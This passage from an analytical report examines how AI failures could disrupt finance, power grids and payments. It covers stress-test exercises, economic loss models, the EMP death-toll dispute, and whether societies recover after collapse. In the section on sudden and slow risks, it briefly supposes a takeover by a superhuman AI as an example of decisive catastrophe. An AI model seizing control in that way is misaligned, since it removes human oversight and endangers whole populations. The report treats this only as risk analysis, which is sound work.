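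International preparations are only recommendations. The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* points out that the FSB can't compel anyone to follow its advice, and Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* says the 12 practices for AI are not meant to be an international standard. Adrian and colleagues also want stronger oversight of AI and cloud suppliers, faster and more consistent incident reports, and coordination with other sectors, because banks depend on electricity and telecoms.

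Reed and colleagues doubt that the usual approach, in which supervisors review what firms have done, can manage the risks of autonomous AI. One reason is that nobody sees the whole system. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how each bank uses it, while the bank knows its own uses but may never hear about the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues propose making developers and other suppliers share more of the responsibility. Microsoft helped fund the research, but as a supplier it would probably face more regulation under this proposal.

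### What the exercises have covered

| Exercise | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ten countries, led by Israel, 2021 | attacks and false news hit currency and bond markets over ten simulated days | officials discussed joint responses, such as bank holidays and delayed debt repayments |
| Bank of England, 2022 | an attacker changes payees' details at two firms | restarting on time with bad data could do more harm than waiting |
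| Quantum Dawn VII, American securities industry, 2023 | a critical supplier has an outage | firms practised communicating and coordinating |
| ECB, 2024 | an attack damages the databases of banks' core systems | banks had recovery plans, but many needed improvement |
| US cybersecurity agency CISA, 2024 | an attack on an AI-enabled system in finance | helped shape a guide to sharing information about AI incidents |

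The ECB's test gives the strongest evidence about repair. All 109 participating banks answered questions and submitted documents, and 28 also had to recover their systems and prove that the recovery had worked. The ECB found that banks needed to get better at meeting their own recovery targets and at assessing their dependence on suppliers. It didn't publish recovery times for each bank, so outsiders can't tell how many would have recovered within a day.

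CISA's exercise came closest to the subject of AI failures, but participants only discussed a cyberattack and didn't have to repair a real system. The supplier outage in Quantum Dawn VII resembles a foundation model that stops responding. None of the five exercises tested a shared model that keeps working but makes the same mistake at many banks. Firms and governments don't publish all their exercises, so private ones may have come closer.

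Officials increasingly support such tests. The British committee asked for AI-specific stress tests, and Linklaters reports that the FSB's practices include adding AI scenarios to firms' exercises. Adrian and colleagues also want exercises to combine the technical failure with its financial effects. A bank that can't send payments for two days may still have to repay its own loans, and it could run out of cash even if repairs are going well.

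Ten banks could test their recovery without touching real money by loading the same faulty model into copies of their payment systems, without telling most of the staff what was wrong with it. The organisers would measure how long each bank took to notice the fault, stop the model and correct the false records. The banks would also need to share one pool of outside specialists, as they would in a real failure.

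Grid operators test their equipment more directly. American standards require them to test black-start plants at least every three years. These tests show that a plant can start without power from the grid, but not that operators can build a stable grid around it. A full rehearsal would require blacking out a region on purpose, so operators mostly rely on simulators. They could add faulty AI forecasts and control settings to those simulators at little extra cost.

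### No independent reviewer

Real outages can also serve as tests, if somebody can find out what happened. In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board used to investigate major cyber incidents. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory boards, including this one and a separate board on AI safety and security, according to *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (Axios, 2025). *Trump shuts down cyber agency investigating Chinese hack of government* (Higgins, 2025) reports that the review board was investigating a Chinese hack of American telecoms companies at the time.

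The board had produced three reports, one of which strongly criticised Microsoft's security, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. But it was never very independent. According to ProPublica's *The President Ordered a Board to Probe a Massive Russian Cyberattack*, it belonged to the department, its vice chair was a Google executive, and it had no full-time staff and no power to demand evidence. President Biden had ordered it to review the SolarWinds hack first, but it never did. Appointing new members would not give the board the power to get the change logs from an unwilling bank.

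The outages of November 2026 showed why such a power would be useful. Officials and outside experts disagreed about the causes, according to Cybernews' *White House cybersecurity chief “fired” following tech outage chaos*. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that Democrats complained the government was slow to explain what had happened. CISA, the agency that helps American organisations defend their systems, had had no confirmed director for 22 months, as Townhall's *Fox News' Laura Ingraham Couldn't Believe We Have No Cybersecurity Czar* (2026) noted.

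Companies sometimes publish good reports about their own failures, as AWS and CrowdStrike did, but AI suppliers rarely explain the root cause of theirs. Other industries use outside investigators. Engineers from unaffected grid operators led the investigation of the Iberian blackout, and Canada's telecoms regulator received an independent review of the Rogers outage. Other companies can learn from that review how an algorithm misjudged the risk of Rogers's upgrade.

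## Could the damage be permanent?

Firms often close for good after a large outage, and an economy can stay poorer for years. It would be far worse if a society could never rebuild its electricity, water, food supply and payments, but no technical fault is known to have done this to a whole country. We know which firms have failed, and economists have modelled losses to whole economies, but arguments about permanent collapse are mostly reasoning about events that have never happened.

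Knight Capital lost its independence and Silicon Valley Bank failed, but other firms took on their customers. Small firms can close with less public attention. In 2016 the JPMorgan Chase Institute found that the median American small business could cover 27 days of normal spending from cash if it had no income, and that a quarter could cover less than 13 days. If a payments outage stopped all income at 100,000 such firms and they kept paying their bills, more than 25,000 would run out of cash within two weeks and more than half within four weeks. In practice many would pay late, and so would their own customers. New firms would eventually replace most of those that closed, though the owners might never get their savings back.

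### An economy that stays poorer

Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year. An outage reduces output by 4% in the first year, 1.5% in the second and 0.5% in the third, after which output returns to normal. The total loss is $60 billion. If the outage instead left the economy 1% smaller permanently, the loss would be only $10 billion a year, but the total would pass $60 billion after six years and keep growing.

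The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have modelled two large outages, and both follow the temporary pattern. In *Business Blackout* (2015), hackers damage 50 of the 676 large generators in the north-eastern United States. The grid collapses and 93 million people lose power. About half the area has electricity again within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. The damaged generators are out of service for three and a half months on average, so the early recovery depends on undamaged plants. The owners of those plants hesitate to reconnect them because nobody knows yet what damaged the others. An unexplained AI fault could delay a restart in the same way.

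To estimate the cost, the study assumes that places without power stop exporting and lose half their consumption and half their labour productivity. In the mildest version, the region has 29.5% of the American population and spends the equivalent of 3.78 days without power. National consumption over a 91-day quarter therefore falls by 0.295 × 0.5 × 3.78/91, or 0.61%. The study then uses an economic model to estimate the effects over five years.

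| Version of the blackout | Time until 90% have power | Generators damaged | Loss to the American economy over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | two weeks | 50 | $243 billion |
| Middle | three weeks | 50 | $544 billion |
| Most severe | four weeks | 100 | $1,024 billion |

The most severe version has 3.7 times as much time without power as the mildest but costs 4.2 times as much. Lloyd's attributes this to indirect losses, which grow as businesses move away and foreign investors choose other countries. Even so, the economy returns to its earlier path before the end of the third year, and the total loss is about 1% of output over five years.

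The payments scenario is worldwide and would cost more. It begins with malicious code in software that financial firms use to confirm transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Lloyd's of London*. Lloyd's (2023) puts the average five-year loss across three levels of severity at $3.5 trillion, including $1.1 trillion for the United States. The most severe version would cost $16 trillion, nearly 3% of what the world produces in five years. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's expects a full recovery by the third year in this scenario too.

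Lloyd's is unclear about how likely this is. It gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance of happening within five years, but also calls it a one-in-30-year event, which would mean about 3.3% every year, making it roughly five times as likely. Lloyd's also says an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to spread this far, because most payment firms run their own software and have few dependencies in common. Firms would lose some of that protection if they all used the same AI models to screen payments or write their software.

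*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026), a paper for the Spanish research foundation Funcas, models AI failures more directly. It presents four illustrative scenarios, without probabilities or a total for the whole economy.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven attack on a very large international bank | 8.5 million devices affected, 8 to 24 hours of disruption | direct losses of $1–2 billion or more |
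| AI-generated panic about a regional bank | $200 billion in assets, 60% of deposits uninsured | 25–40% of deposits leave in 12 hours |
| AI traders react to false news | banks and funds use similar models to read the news | share indices fall by 10–12% in a day |
| AI or cloud supplier fails | 12 to 48 hours of disruption | several very large banks disrupted at once |

None of these scenarios ends in permanent damage to the financial system, but that is almost inevitable because Rodríguez Fernández bases the shocks on past events from which the wider system recovered. These include the run on Silicon Valley Bank, the crashes of 2010 and 2024 and the CrowdStrike outage. His scenarios are useful for judging how large a familiar kind of loss could become, but not whether people could recover from a new kind.

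The Lloyd's studies have a similar limit. They assume how long the blackout lasts, so the model can't show whether the power would come back. The recovery by year three is probably partly built into the model as well, because models of this type usually assume that long-run output depends on workers, equipment and technology, and a temporary shock leaves most of those intact. GDP also leaves out deaths, and the work of replacing a burnt-out generator adds to it.

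A banking crisis seems the most likely way for an outage to leave an economy permanently poorer. In 2008 the economists Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena found that output was typically still several per cent below its old trend ten years after a banking crisis. The blackout model includes a fall in confidence of 5% to 20%, but that is a rough substitute for banks failing because thousands of borrowers couldn't repay their loans. If an outage did ruin many banks, three years would be a very optimistic estimate for recovery.

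### When stocks run out before the repair

A society's ability to rebuild depends partly on whether its food, fuel and clean water last until the repairs are done. Suppose a city has enough diesel for five days of normal use without deliveries. If people cut their use to 60% of normal and deliveries cover 30% of normal use, the diesel lasts 5/(0.6 − 0.3) days, or almost 17. If deliveries cover 60%, the city doesn't run out as long as people keep to the reduced use.

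When several sectors fail together, deliveries fall and repairs take longer. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, fuel stations close, card payments stop and few cash machines work. Water pumps lose power, and mobile phone networks begin to shut down after several hours. Without phones, the emergency services struggle to find out which areas need help first. By the second week people run short of food and water, and many are afraid to go out after dark.

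Some natural events could cause a much longer blackout. A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 would leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for several weeks to two years and cost $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion, according to a Lloyd's estimate in Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Report Highlights Solar Storm Threat as Emerging Risk* (2013). Storms of this size seem to occur about once in 150 years. The longest blackouts are plausible because large transformers can take years to replace.

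### The dispute over nine deaths in ten

The most alarming estimates of the harm from a long blackout come from a debate about nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion high above a country produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), which can damage electronics and drive strong currents through power lines. Congress set up an EMP Commission in 2001 to study the threat. Pry (2014), who had worked for it, told Congress that an EMP attack or a severe solar storm could kill nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society.

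The figure has a weak basis. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes a 2008 hearing where Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a novel, *One Second After*, in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack. The commission's chairman, William Graham, replied that this was in the right range. He reasoned that a basically rural economy could support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time.

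Other people close to the debate have cited very different estimates. Lowell Wood, another member, said the commission expected tens of millions of deaths, and perhaps many more, if the power stayed off for over a year. According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, told a Senate committee that one estimate was that two thirds of the population would die, and another was 90%. In a population of about 300 million, these estimates range from perhaps 30 million deaths to 270 million. Nobody appears to have published a detailed calculation behind any of them.

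Wood compared life after such a blackout to the 1880s, when the United States had 50 to 63 million people, roughly twice Graham's 30 million. The comparison could be too optimistic, because people in the 1880s had horses, hand tools and the skills to use them, or too pessimistic, because they couldn't import grain from countries with modern farms.

Most critics question whether the blackout would last a year, rather than how many people it would kill. EPRI (2019), a research institute for the electricity industry, concluded that an EMP could cause a regional blackout but not a nationwide one. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other large outages if utilities installed protection against the first, fastest part of the pulse. It also found little damage to large transformers. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents American electricity companies, says that between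 three and 21 of them are at risk.

The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force replied in its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) that the grid would stay unprotected if the government relied on EPRI's methods. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, an EPRI engineer acknowledged that the institute had studied only the transmission system, while a real pulse "would hit everything".

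The commission also claimed that a small nuclear bomb could produce as strong a pulse as a much larger one, but the physicist Richard Garwin and Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, were sceptical, according to AlterNet's *The Next Fake Threat* (2005). EPRI and the commission both have interests to consider. More than 60 American utilities supported EPRI's research and might have to pay for protection, while Militarist Monitor's *About the EMP Commission* calls the commission a cornerstone of right-wing defence advocacy.

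The closest real test is probably Puerto Rico. In September 2017 Hurricane Maria cut power to the whole island, which had about 3.3 million people, and some customers waited 11 months to get it back. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 more deaths than usual by the end of February 2018, or about 0.09% of the population. The storm itself and the damage to hospitals and roads contributed to those deaths. But Puerto Rico received food, fuel and repair crews from the mainland, so we can't tell from its experience what would happen if no help came.

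The EMP estimates matter for an AI failure only if it keeps the power off across a whole country for many months. An EMP damages equipment directly, but a wrong forecast or a blocked payment doesn't.

### Could people rebuild after a collapse?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that people would probably recover even from a worldwide collapse of civilization. Farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world, and survivors of a modern collapse would start with domesticated crops, books and plenty of usable metal. Ord also points to the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and half of Europe's people without ending European civilization.

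One objection is that earlier generations have used up the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. Ord thinks abandoned mines and salvaged materials would more than make up for this. However, Ord is asking whether humanity could eventually recover, which might take centuries. Under the grades used for outages, a country whose payments and electricity stayed off for 30 years would count as "not restored", even if later generations lived well.

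Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make a similar distinction. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its potential. They classify AI-enabled attacks on a nation's financial systems or infrastructure as catastrophic, and cite a judgment that an irrecoverable collapse is extremely unlikely. A tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people, over twice the population of the United States, so most of the world would still be able to help even if the United States collapsed completely.

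### Sudden disasters and slow decline

An AI failure might also do permanent harm by weakening a society gradually. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative AI risks. A decisive catastrophe results from a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superhuman AI. In an accumulative one, smaller harms build up over years and make society fragile, until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived. Grey and Segerie use the same division for risks that arise from AI's place in society. Their accumulative risks include mass unemployment, concentrated power and "enfeeblement", the loss of human abilities through dependence on AI.

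The loss of repair skills shows how this could work. Suppose a fault takes three days to repair, and a country's essential stocks last ten days. As experienced engineers retire and AI takes over their work, the repair takes 10% longer each year. For 12 years, every outage ends before the stocks run out. In the thirteenth year the repair takes 10.4 days, and the same fault causes a disaster.

Those first 12 years would look like a good record of recovery, but the tripling of repair times would be a warning. A government could watch for such a rise by timing the same recovery exercise every year with the AI tools switched off. Nobody has shown that repair times are rising, and better AI could just as easily make them fall.

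### What 30 recoveries would prove

Past recoveries are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose 30 national-scale outages all ended in recovery. If each had the same independent chance p of being irrecoverable, the probability of 30 recoveries would be (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. The rule of three is a quick approximation of this limit. If n outages all end in recovery, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, or 10% for 30 outages.

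The table shows how little a clean record can rule out.

| True chance that an outage is irrecoverable | Probability that all 30 end in recovery |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

A record of 30 recoveries makes a 10% chance that an outage is irrecoverable look doubtful, but it hardly helps us choose between 1% and 0.1%. We would need about 300 outages, all ending in recovery, to bring the upper limit down to 1%. There aren't that many comparable cases, and grids and banks have changed so much that outages from 50 years ago may not be a good guide.

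None of the 30 would be an AI failure that spread across several sectors, because no such failure has happened. If we count only such failures, n is zero and the rule gives no upper limit. Using the other outages means assuming that AI failures would be about as recoverable as the blackouts, crashes and software faults we have seen. They could be harder to repair, for example if nobody can tell which records are wrong, or easier, if a supplier can replace the faulty model in minutes.

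### Why the true figure is probably well below 10%

The 10% is only the highest rate that the record can't comfortably exclude, and it doesn't account for what we know about how outages end. The rule of three would give the same figure for 30 tosses of an unfamiliar coin as for 30 blackouts, but engineers know what a grid or a bank needs to restart.

An outage becomes permanent only if people lose something they can't replace, or can't keep going until they have replaced it. One good copy of a program is enough to restore any number of computers. Protective relays usually disconnect power equipment before it burns out. Unaffected regions can send food, technicians and electricity, which France supplied to Spain's grid in 2025. During repairs, people ration fuel, pay in cash and keep records on paper.

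An AI failure would have to defeat nearly all of these defences at once to cause permanent damage. Suppose 5% of national-scale outages last long enough to use up essential stocks. In 10% of those, the country has also lost equipment or records it can't do without, and in 10% of that group, no outside help arrives. About one outage in 2,000 would then be irrecoverable. These conditions may well be related, because whatever destroys the equipment could also hit the neighbours who would have helped. If the last two probabilities are 30% and 50% instead, the result is about one in 130, still far below one in ten.

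These numbers are invented, but real evidence could improve each of them. Engineers can count spare transformers, test backups and measure how long fuel supplies last. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step towards a permanent AI catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that showing AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that people couldn't recover. Evidence could also raise an estimate, for example if it showed that one faulty AI tool controlled the relays in neighbouring countries too.

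Lebanon's experience suggests that an outage could also last because there isn't enough money to end it. In 2019 Lebanese banks began blocking most withdrawals from dollar accounts, and savers were still largely locked out years later. By 2021 the state electricity company could supply only a few hours of power a day. The banks couldn't repay their depositors and the state couldn't afford enough fuel, though most of the equipment still worked and no software fault was to blame. People turned to cash and private generators. Adding Lebanon to the list of 30 would raise the upper limit from about 10% to about 14%. Lebanon's experience also suggests that the same AI failure would be much more likely to do lasting damage in a country that was already close to bankruptcy, because it might not be able to pay for the repairs.
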